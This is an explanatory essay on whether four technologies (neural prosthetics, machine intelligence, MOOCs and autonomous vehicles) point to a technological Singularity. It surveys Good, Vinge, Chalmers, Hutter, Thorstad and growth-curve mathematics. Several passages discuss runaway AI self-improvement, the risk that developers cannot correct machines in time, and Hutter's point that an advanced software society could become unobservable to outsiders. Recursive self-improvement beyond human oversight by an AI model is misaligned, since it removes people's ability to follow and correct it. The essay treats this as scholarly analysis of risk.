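# Do prosthetics, machine intelligence, MOOCs and autonomous vehicles point toward a technological Singularity?

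## The idea of a Singularity and the four trends offered as evidence

The technological Singularity is a conjectured runaway transition in which machine intelligence improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and people can no longer predict the future. Writers usually propose that this would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design better machines, which design still better ones, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of the best humans in practically every field.

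Nobody has observed a technological Singularity, so the case for expecting one rests on argument and on trends. Progress in four technologies can look like part of that case: prosthetics that connect to the nervous system, machine intelligence, university courses open to anyone on the internet, and self-driving vehicles. These seem to have little in common, but a list of possible routes to superhuman intelligence could connect them to a single event. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew up that list in 1993, when the idea of a Singularity was already more than thirty years old.

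### Where the idea came from

The earliest source that writers on the Singularity usually cite is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician who helped to found modern computing and died in February 1957. Stanislaw Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about how technology was accelerating and changing human life. Things seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on as before. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir, follows a comment about whether people will go on valuing abstract science, and does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann's own published writing from the period shows a similar concern with ordinary progress going very fast. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) wrote that even smaller technical changes than those then in prospect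 "profoundly transform political and social relationships".

The idea of a self-improving machine came from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, an IBM research report, Good (1959) reasoned that people could set a sufficiently good machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, at many times the expense, or of the baby Newton for a little more money. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one. Good expected science to develop "explosively" after that, meaning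 faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The same essay contains some early objections. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that retrieve information superbly and write uninspired poetry very quickly, but he thought this unlikely. In a note he added that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable organisational problems, as large companies and countries do. The volume's editor inserted a caution that some scientific problems might be hard enough to delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

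Most later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

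Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is close to true by definition. But an intelligence explosion would not "unquestionably" follow, because the definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be or how soon it would arrive. A series of ever smaller improvements, each taking longer than the one before, would fit the premises just as well. Good was wrong to forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. His guess about its design was more accurate. He expected vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

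Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, attached the word to the mechanism. He did so first in a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and then at length in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The essay circulates under several titles; it is Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, and also *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The term comes from mathematics. As CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, an essay from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains, it applies where the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* later popularised it further.) Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed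 four ways it might come about:

- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science improves the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on how steadily hardware had improved. He offered an analogy for the runaway. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. They would speed up progress, which would include creating even more intelligent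 minds at shorter and shorter intervals.

In the essay, Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, in his view, fast progress would yield only a glut of technical riches. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, again described the essential change as creativity and intellect surpassing those of present-day humans. A technology can therefore improve very quickly, and change daily life, without being a step towards a Singularity in his sense.

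Vinge also expected that, as the Singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and even radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would have failed to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Some computers would still be very powerful and good at many things, but there would be no runaway improvement.

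### Where the four technologies come in

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for routes to a Singularity that enhance human intelligence, and he included prosthetics among them. He thought these routes were very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and building on a working mind should take less effort than building a new one.

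A prosthesis is an artificial device that replaces a missing or impaired part of the body. The prostheses relevant to machine intelligence, unlike a plain artificial leg, have a neural interface, which records from or stimulates the nervous system so that a person can control or sense something through a machine. The cochlear implant is the familiar example. Griffith Review describes how surgeons place the device in the skull, where it supplies signals that the brain interprets as sound. Other people, including the engineer Kevin Warwick, have used implants to add a sense that humans do not normally have. Warwick has compared his experience to the way a bat senses the world.

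Vinge's essay describes limb prosthetics as an "exciting, near-term step toward direct communication" between nerves and silicon, but he was careful not to understate how far they were from anything superhuman. A link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but that would take detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel to those the brain already has would be far harder still, and Vinge said that pushing a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain would not do it. He suggested having the grid in place while an embryo's brain was forming, starting with animals. A better artificial hand therefore advances the interface route only by improving some of the parts, because it restores an ability rather than exceeding the human range.

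Machine intelligence follows the AI route directly. The term covers computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as understanding language, recognising objects, proving theorems or writing software. Developers of today's leading systems train a model instead of writing out the rules of the task. They adjust a very large set of numbers, step by step, until the model's outputs match examples or score well on some measure. This takes a great deal of computation. The field uses "compute" to mean the amount of computation that developers use to train AI models, run them or test research ideas, and AI companies spend a large part of their money on it. Of the four technologies, only machine intelligence fits Good's argument, because only it might design better machines.

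A MOOC, or massive open online course, is an internet course that anyone can join, with no limit on enrolment. A lecturer typically records the teaching once, software marks most of the exercises, and students help each other in forums, so adding a student costs almost nothing. Vinge wrote before MOOCs existed, but he did discuss the internet as a combined tool of humans and machines. He said that progress there was the fastest on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was Usenet, the discussion network of the time. He believed that the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not been able to draw on Usenet's "group mind".

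MOOCs could add trained and connected people to a network of that kind, and some of them might go on to do AI research. This is an interpretation of the network route, and Vinge never made the connection himself. He imagined a network whose users jointly amount to a superhuman intelligence, which is more than this interpretation requires of MOOCs. A course that brings a million people up to the level of a good undergraduate increases the number of capable people without making anyone more capable than the best existing minds.

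Autonomous vehicles drive themselves, at least in some places and conditions, without a human ready to take over. Much of what carmakers sell as self-driving does not meet that description. The usual scale of driving automation has six levels and comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
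| 1 | Either steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed together | Watches the road at all times and remains responsible |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain places and conditions, and reaches a safe stop on its own if something fails | Rides as a passenger while the vehicle is within those limits |
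| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human driver could | Rides as a passenger |

The important difference is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, a person is responsible for safety, either all the time or on request, while from level 4 the vehicle must operate safely without human help. "Autonomous vehicle" here means level 4 or 5.

None of Vinge's four routes to the Singularity involves cars. Vinge does mention autonomous devices, but as places where a post-human world might use machines of roughly human ability, which makes them a consequence of the Singularity rather than a cause. Vehicles fit most naturally as a test of the AI route, because driving requires a machine to perceive a cluttered world, predict what other people will do and act within a second or so, and mistakes can injure people. This too is an interpretation, not part of Vinge's list. On this reading, a robotaxi is evidence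 of how competent machines have become. Whether the driving system also helps anyone build better AI is a separate question.

### The Ubiquity symposium

In 2014 Espen Andersen, an associate editor of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publication *Ubiquity*, asked a group of specialists about the Singularity. He writes in *ACM Ubiquity's Singularity Symposium* (Andersen, 2014) that he had failed to get "a clear and concise explanation" of whether and when it would happen. *Ubiquity* published five essays between his opening and closing statements. The computer scientist Ernest Davis covered the AI route with an essay on the state of the art in AI, and Warwick covered the interface route with one on human enhancement.

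Most popular forecasts of a Singularity depend on a step from exponential growth in technology to a transition in intelligence, which the title of Peter Cochrane's contribution, "Exponential Technology and The Singularity", names. *Quantifying machine intelligence mathematically* (2022), from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS), announced a later talk in which Cochrane proposed that quantifying machine intelligence, as distinct from biological intelligence, could quell the debate over AI's future. The proposal has some merit, because engineers can count transistors or arithmetic operations and plot their exponential growth, but without an agreed unit of intelligence they cannot yet show that intelligence is growing the same way.

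In *Computers Vs. Humanity* (2014), Liah Greenfeld and Mark Simes of Boston University gave the most radical answer by rejecting the question. Asking whether computers will outcompete us assumes that human intelligence and computing capacity are comparable, which they held to be false. Their argument starts by distinguishing signs from symbols. Animals respond to signs, which carry information from some physical or chemical aspect of the thing they indicate. Humans live mainly among symbols, such as words, whose meaning is a matter of choice and depends on their relations to other symbols, and so keeps changing and multiplying. People pass on their ways of life through symbols, while other species pass theirs on genetically. Greenfeld and Simes called this symbolic process culture, and described the mind as the same process in one person, or "culture in the brain".

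Greenfeld and Simes therefore argue that a brain and a computer differ only in how much information they handle and how quickly, but that a mind is not a kind of brain, so making hardware more complex will not turn it into a mind. They say believers in the Singularity make the same mistake as neuroscientists who hope to find the source of human thought in the sheer number of neural connections. In their view, culture organises those connections, which is why billions of brains are organised in such similar ways.

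This objection has force against Vinge's reliance on hardware, since he treated raw computing power as most of the problem, but it is weaker against the Singularity itself. An intelligence explosion requires machines that do AI research well, whether or not they think or have minds in Greenfeld and Simes's sense. Their further claim, that no code structure begins to approximate the creativity of symbolic culture, was about the technology of 2014. They also advised that any attempt to replicate human intelligence should focus on symbols. Developers have since trained language models on an enormous part of humanity's written symbols, and those models produce large amounts of new, meaningful text. The claim about code now looks weak, though the distinction between mind and brain may still hold.

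Peter Denning, the editor of *Ubiquity*, judged the increasing intelligence of computers a smaller threat than the "apparently mundane march of automated bureaucracies" in *The Technological Singularity, What About an Unintelligent Singularity?* (2014). He added that no bad outcome is inevitable, because humans teaming with machines are far more intelligent than either alone. Vinge had made nearly the same observation in 1993, that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, but he took it as a sign that the Singularity might come through people. Denning's confidence depends on humans continuing to contribute to the team, which they would stop doing in an intelligence explosion.

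### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

When a technology improves gradually, people can find out why an early version went wrong and correct the next one. A runaway would leave little time for that. Good wrote in 1959 that an explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that it would be important to give them the aim of serving human beings. If each generation of machines designs the next within weeks, developers may have to get that aim right before they have seen how it fails. Vinge thought that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. The philosopher David Thorstad's critical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists more than half a dozen institutes and companies where the hypothesis has shaped discussion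 of existential risk from AI, including the Center for AI Safety and the AI developer Anthropic. AI could still cause a catastrophe without a runaway, and slow progress does not guarantee that anyone heeds the warnings. But the speed of change affects which precautions are worth preparing now, because some, such as learning from accidents, need time between one generation of machines and the next.

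## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

People who disagree about the Singularity are often arguing about different things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for another. At least three claims go by the name:

- The acceleration claim is that technology in general improves faster and faster, with consequences that are hard to foresee.
- The surpassing claim is that machines will come to exceed the best humans in most intellectual work.
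- The runaway claim is that machines which exceed humans will improve one another so quickly that they leave humans far behind.

Good and Vinge made the runaway claim. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) similarly separated a loose sense of "singularity", ever faster change with unpredictable results, from a core sense, Good's intelligence explosion. In a third, very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Physics probably forbids that, but Chalmers saw little reason to think that human thought is close to the physical limits, so an explosion that stopped at those limits could still far exceed human intelligence.

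A trend can support the acceleration claim and neither of the others. Digital cameras improved exponentially and displaced film, but people designed every generation of them. A trend can also support only the surpassing claim. Chess programs have beaten the best humans for many years, but none of them can write another chess program. The same might happen with general ability. If engineers raised the ability of AI systems by an equal amount every year, the systems would eventually pass the human level and then keep improving at the same rate, because people would still be doing the work.

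The AI researcher Toby Walsh held roughly this view in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argued that runaway improvement would not follow, since people might have to program much of the improvement themselves.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers broke the surpassing and runaway claims into steps that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. His terms are AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, meaning one more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Since "AI" usually has a wider meaning, "human-level AI" is a clearer name for his starting point. The argument then has three premises:

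1. Equivalence: people will build human-level AI before long.
2. Extension: once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be superintelligence before too long. Chalmers was deliberately cautious about dates. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if the change were less abrupt than Vinge had in mind.

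Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him set aside the objection that a simulated brain would lack a mind. The evolutionary argument has a subtler weakness, which is that intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and anyone able to ask how likely it was must live somewhere it did evolve. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers (2012) took this weakness seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

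The extension premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Nor is brain simulation, since copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers also allowed that people with sufficiently powerful brain implants would count as AI+, which gives prosthetics a possible place in the argument. He expected such people to be at best a first stage, because slow biological tissue would eventually hold them back.

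The amplification premise is a more careful version of Good's intelligence explosion. The first machine that is more intelligent than its designer exceeds that designer by some margin δ. If that machine can design another that exceeds it by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

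Total improvement depends heavily on whether the gains stay constant or shrink with each generation. If every generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations bring a hundredfold improvement. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, all the generations together add only about 21%. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so an observer who has seen only one generation of improvement cannot tell which series it belongs to.

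Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are war, energy shortages, lack of interest and a legal ban. Inability doesn't count as a defeater, because it would make the premise itself false. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will, including deliberate prevention. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that their government would not try to prevent such AI, for fear that another country would build it first. The book draft *Ethics and Superintelligence* also casts doubt on prevention, pointing out that humanity failed to halt the development of ever more powerful nuclear weapons even after seeing what they did.

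### Whether anyone would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter agreed with most of this and asked who could observe an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds, the insiders, running on computers that rapidly grow more powerful while ordinary people, the outsiders, watch.

If the extra power speeds up the insiders and their simulated surroundings equally, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power goes into creating more insiders, each one is no more intelligent than before. Outsiders would see the insiders' affairs speed up, and for a while could follow them by replaying recordings slowly, but would then lose track. Perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, and Hutter suspected that an advanced software society might look like noise too. He concluded that computing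 could explode in speed without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing an explosion of intelligence.

Chalmers was more hopeful about detection. He thought some processes would probably not speed up, so insiders could compare themselves with those. Better algorithms should also change how insiders think, as well as how fast. Outsiders would probably feel some external effects, though he agreed that they were unlikely to observe the whole process.

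The early stages matter most for judging the evidence now, and in Hutter's account they include a measurable change. People and their factories make the first computers, then humans do less of the work as the insiders take over the designing. This decline in the human share of the work of improving computers and AI should be visible long before events become incomprehensible. Hutter also thought an explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms, so on his view the supply of hardware is worth watching too.

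Whether intelligence appears to explode also depends on how it is measured. Hutter favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, scored between 0 and 1, so the score cannot grow without limit. But if a program's score *I* rises steadily towards 1, and someone plots 1/(1−*I*) instead, the plotted value does grow without limit. Walsh makes the related point that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments about catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini suggest that people may be able to rank systems by intelligence without being able to say that one has 10% more of it than another. If so, the proportionality thesis cannot even be formulated.

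Chalmers avoids this problem by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument requires only an ability, such as programming, that makes its holder better at building systems with that same ability, and a link between it and other abilities people care about, such as doing science. Researchers can measure such abilities in units that are meaningful on their own, such as hours of work or error rates. The link is a separate assumption, though. Programming ability might grow explosively and raise scientific ability too, while wisdom stayed roughly the same.

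### Objections to the premises

Many popular arguments for a Singularity extrapolate from hardware, and critics have seriously weakened them. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, objects that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Dubhashi and Lappin's *AI Dangers* (Communications of the ACM, 2017) calls the step from exponential chip performance to exponential AI a misplaced analogy. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

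Chalmers had already conceded that hardware trends are a poor guide, since he thought software was the bigger obstacle. He replied that speed could still matter once the software is good enough. A being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us, even if each of its thoughts were of an ordinary human kind. Speeding up a research laboratory would achieve a lot, even if speeding up a dog might not.

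Dubhashi and Lappin also judged that the case for danger from superintelligence rests on "mere logical possibility". Part of their evidence is now out of date. In 2017 they could point out that recent advances were in narrow tasks and nearly all needed data that people had labelled, but developers have since built general-purpose language models mainly from unlabelled text. Dubhashi and Lappin also observed that AI systems were not improving themselves in the way Good had imagined. That was fair at the time, and it is the part of their objection most worth checking again.

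Walsh argues that being able to do a task differs from being able to get better at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but deep learning itself had improved through people's hard work, not through better speech recognition. Humans, too, find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn. This distinction is a good reason to discount most impressive AI results as evidence of runaway self-improvement. It applies less to a system whose task is AI research, because doing that task well overlaps with getting better at it. Developers can also rewrite a program's learning algorithm, which nobody can do with a brain.

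Walsh also objects that advocates treat human intelligence as a tipping point without showing that it is one. People may not be clever enough to build a machine that can start the runaway process, and even a superhuman machine may not be clever enough to do so. He allows that a tipping point could exist at some other level. His objection therefore counts against expecting a runaway as soon as machines match us, but one could still come later.

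Thorstad criticizes the proportionality thesis itself. Chalmers had supported it mainly with the example of Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, but who designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms seem right. They leave the thesis possible but with almost no evidence, which is odd for the assumption the argument depends on most. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentaries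 had focused on it.

Bales and colleagues think the thesis is less outlandish than it sounds. It only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++, and each step may be slow and indirect. A better AI system might give human engineers an idea that, after years of trial and error, leads to a better designer. But this defence allows for a process that has years between steps and involves human engineers. Such a process could still produce superintelligence eventually, though people could follow it as it happened.

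A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody that helps show what the thesis adds. In it, a superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect such an explosion. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and pupils' brains have limited capacity. Good's argument has the same form, so to be convincing it also needs evidence that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

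Other objections appeal to ultimate limits. Walsh notes that physical law constrains any machine, that some problems are undecidable however fast the computer, and that intelligence may have a ceiling not far above our own. Chalmers finds it implausible that evolution happened to stop near the maximum possible intelligence. Computational limits also allow large differences in intelligence, since a computable process could in principle be as intelligent as a mouse or as Einstein. A ceiling would defeat the amplification premise only if it were close to the human level, and neither side has direct evidence about where it is.

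### Objections to the speed

Some objections accept the premises but dispute the words "soon after". Chalmers supports those words by assuming that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He quotes an early version of the idea from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the times for all the doublings add up to four years.

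That calculation assumes that the whole design cycle speeds up along with the researchers. Thorstad points out that better hardware also requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time can become arbitrarily fast but the rest cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, which would be an enormous change but not runaway growth.

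Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and for fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so handing the research to machines would not remove it. He makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). To support the idea of a runaway, Bostrom assumed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, but economists estimate that the research effort behind better chips had risen eighteen-fold.

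The best reply comes from a commenter in an online discussion of the paper, below a summary by Riley Harris. The commenter accepted that ideas get harder to find, but argued that standard models of economic growth include strong diminishing returns and still predict accelerating growth, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and its output can pay for more AI workers. The number of researchers then grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, though whether this would happen in practice has to be measured. Slower discovery of new ideas would only delay amplification, but the amplification premise would be false if the gains shrank towards a limit, as in the 21% series.

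Thorstad's most general point is that a long period of accelerating growth would be so unusual that believing in it takes unusually strong evidence. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence against this kind of criticism, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, it offers evidence of fast growth in machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. Offering evidence is the right sort of response to Thorstad's point, but retreating to a weaker claim helps only if readers keep the two versions separate.

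### What happens when the definition shifts

The discussion under Harris's summary shows how easily people lose track of the claim. After the commenter cited models of economic growth, another participant answered that the paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Someone else proposed using "singularity" to mean that the economy grows tenfold within a decade, and noted that this could happen while humans remained easily in control. Evidence that would settle one of these questions might have little bearing on another.

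Published writing has the same problem. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Singularity University uses "singularity" to mean little more than the disruption caused when a technology such as digital photography overtakes an older one. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* applies the word both to a merger of humans with superintelligent machines, which it describes as unlikely, and to automation by large numbers of AI agents, which it describes as a disturbing threat. A reader could conclude from that article either that a singularity is likely or that it is unlikely.

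Suppose someone shows that robotaxi rides double every year and that the cars drive more safely than people, then concludes that a Singularity is near. The first fact supports the acceleration claim, and the second supports the surpassing claim for one task. Neither bears on the runaway claim, although both sound like progress towards it. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake by showing that nothing grows to infinity and concluding that machines will never far exceed us.

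An observation supports a premise only if it would be less likely were the premise false. By that standard, these are the observations to look for:

| Claim or premise | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Many technologies improve by a rising percentage each year | Improvement slows across most technologies |
| Equivalence (human-level AI) | One system matches ordinary people on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | Systems stay good only at the narrow tasks their developers prepared them for |
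| Extension (AI+) | Developers push the same methods past the best humans in field after field | Performance levels off near the human level whatever developers try |
| Amplification (AI++) | Each generation of AI improves the next by at least as much as before, while people do less of the work | The gains shrink with each generation, or people still supply the decisive ideas |
| Link between abilities | Systems that get better at AI research also get better at science and engineering | Systems get better at AI research and at little else |
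| Speed | The time between comparable improvements keeps falling as AI takes over the work | Experiments, factories or power supplies keep that time from falling |
| No defeaters | Developers keep the money, energy and legal permission to continue | War, shortage or an enforced ban stops them |

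## Telling steady growth from runaway growth

Judging whether AI progress is speeding up means reading growth curves, which are easy to misread by eye. Growth that is about to level off can look for years like growth that is about to run away. A curve also doesn't show whether progress is speeding up because the technology is helping to improve itself or only because more people are working on it.

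### Three growth curves

In exponential growth, a quantity *A* rises in proportion to its own size:

dA/dt = kA

The left side is the rate at which *A* changes over time, and *k* is a constant. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow like this. *A* takes the same time to go from one million to two million as it took to go from 1 to 2, and it never becomes infinite.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, *K*:

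dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While *A* is far below the ceiling *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The plot looks like a stretched letter S, so people usually call it an S-curve.

In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises faster than *A* does:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and *b* is a number greater than zero. Under this equation, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doublings in Yudkowsky's example, which took two years, then one year, then six months, fit the equation with *b* = 1. Because the doubling times add up to a finite total, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Walsh observes that many people who predict a technological Singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never reaches such a point.

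A real quantity can follow a hyperbola for a very long time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. Extending that curve would have given an infinite population, but the growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

The three curves are similar at first. For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, an exponential that doubles every five years, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 50 can all start at 1 and reach 4 after ten years.

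| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 15 | 16 | 24 |
| 30 | 41 | 64 | 297 |
| 40 | 75 | 256 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 92 | 1,024 | infinite |

The three curves differ by less than 5% during the first ten years, but by year 40 the hyperbola is nearly 300 times as high as the S-curve. Nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to detect the early difference. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient differ by a factor of about ten.

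Doubling times distinguish the curves better than their heights do. The exponential doubles every five years. The hyperbola's first three doublings take 5.3, 4.7 and 4.2 years. The S-curve's first three take 5.0, 5.0 and 5.2 years, and its sixth takes more than nine. Comparing doubling times requires several doublings and a consistent way of measuring them, but an observer in year 10 has seen only two.

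### Kurzweil's extrapolation

Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known attempt to predict the date of the Singularity from a growth curve. He argues that technology builds on its own products. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, so improvement speeds up as the technology advances. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. But when vacuum tubes approached their limits, transistors took over, and integrated circuits followed. Joined end to end, the S-curves form an exponential, and he believes that its percentage growth rate is itself rising.

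In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he described 2045 mainly as when people will have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold.

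The 2029 date looked implausibly early to many researchers in 2005 and no longer does. If it proves right, that will support the claim that machines will match people, but the claim of runaway growth needs separate evidence.

Kurzweil does not expect a mathematical singularity. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log(A) because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. That equation gives double exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite. The choice is sensible, but it weakens the case for any particular date. Unlike a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a specific date, a double exponential has no special point, so 2045 is only the year when Kurzweil's curve crosses a level he considers momentous.

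### Three replies to the extrapolation

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, replied that natural growth processes follow S-curves and that an exponential is only the early part of one. He fitted an S-curve to a list of milestones in cosmic and human history that Kurzweil had also used, and concluded that the rate of change was near its peak and would decline. Modis is surely right that growth ends somewhere, but his method is much weaker at finding where, because an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and one with a ceiling of a million are nearly identical in their first few doublings.

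In *Life Before Earth*, the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon (2013) objected to judging growth by a single technology. They argued that computer speed doubles quickly because economies direct money to whatever is limiting them at the time, and computing will not always be the bottleneck. They preferred broader measures. The number of scientific publications doubled about every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25. From these they concluded that the complexity of civilisation doubles roughly every 20 years, about twenty times more slowly than the most celebrated technologies, and they saw no sign of an approaching Singularity.

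Sharov and Gordon's other figures could support Kurzweil's view, however. They estimate that the complexity of genomes doubled every 376 million years and that brain size in the human lineage doubled every 3.2 million years. They accept that growth accelerated in the past but expect the present doubling time to stay the same. The three doubling times are for different quantities, so they don't show that any one quantity's growth is accelerating, but they also give no reason to think that acceleration has ended. Sharov and Gordon also predicted that computing would be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades. That was a poor forecast, but it doesn't undermine their main objection that faster chips are not the same as a more capable civilisation.

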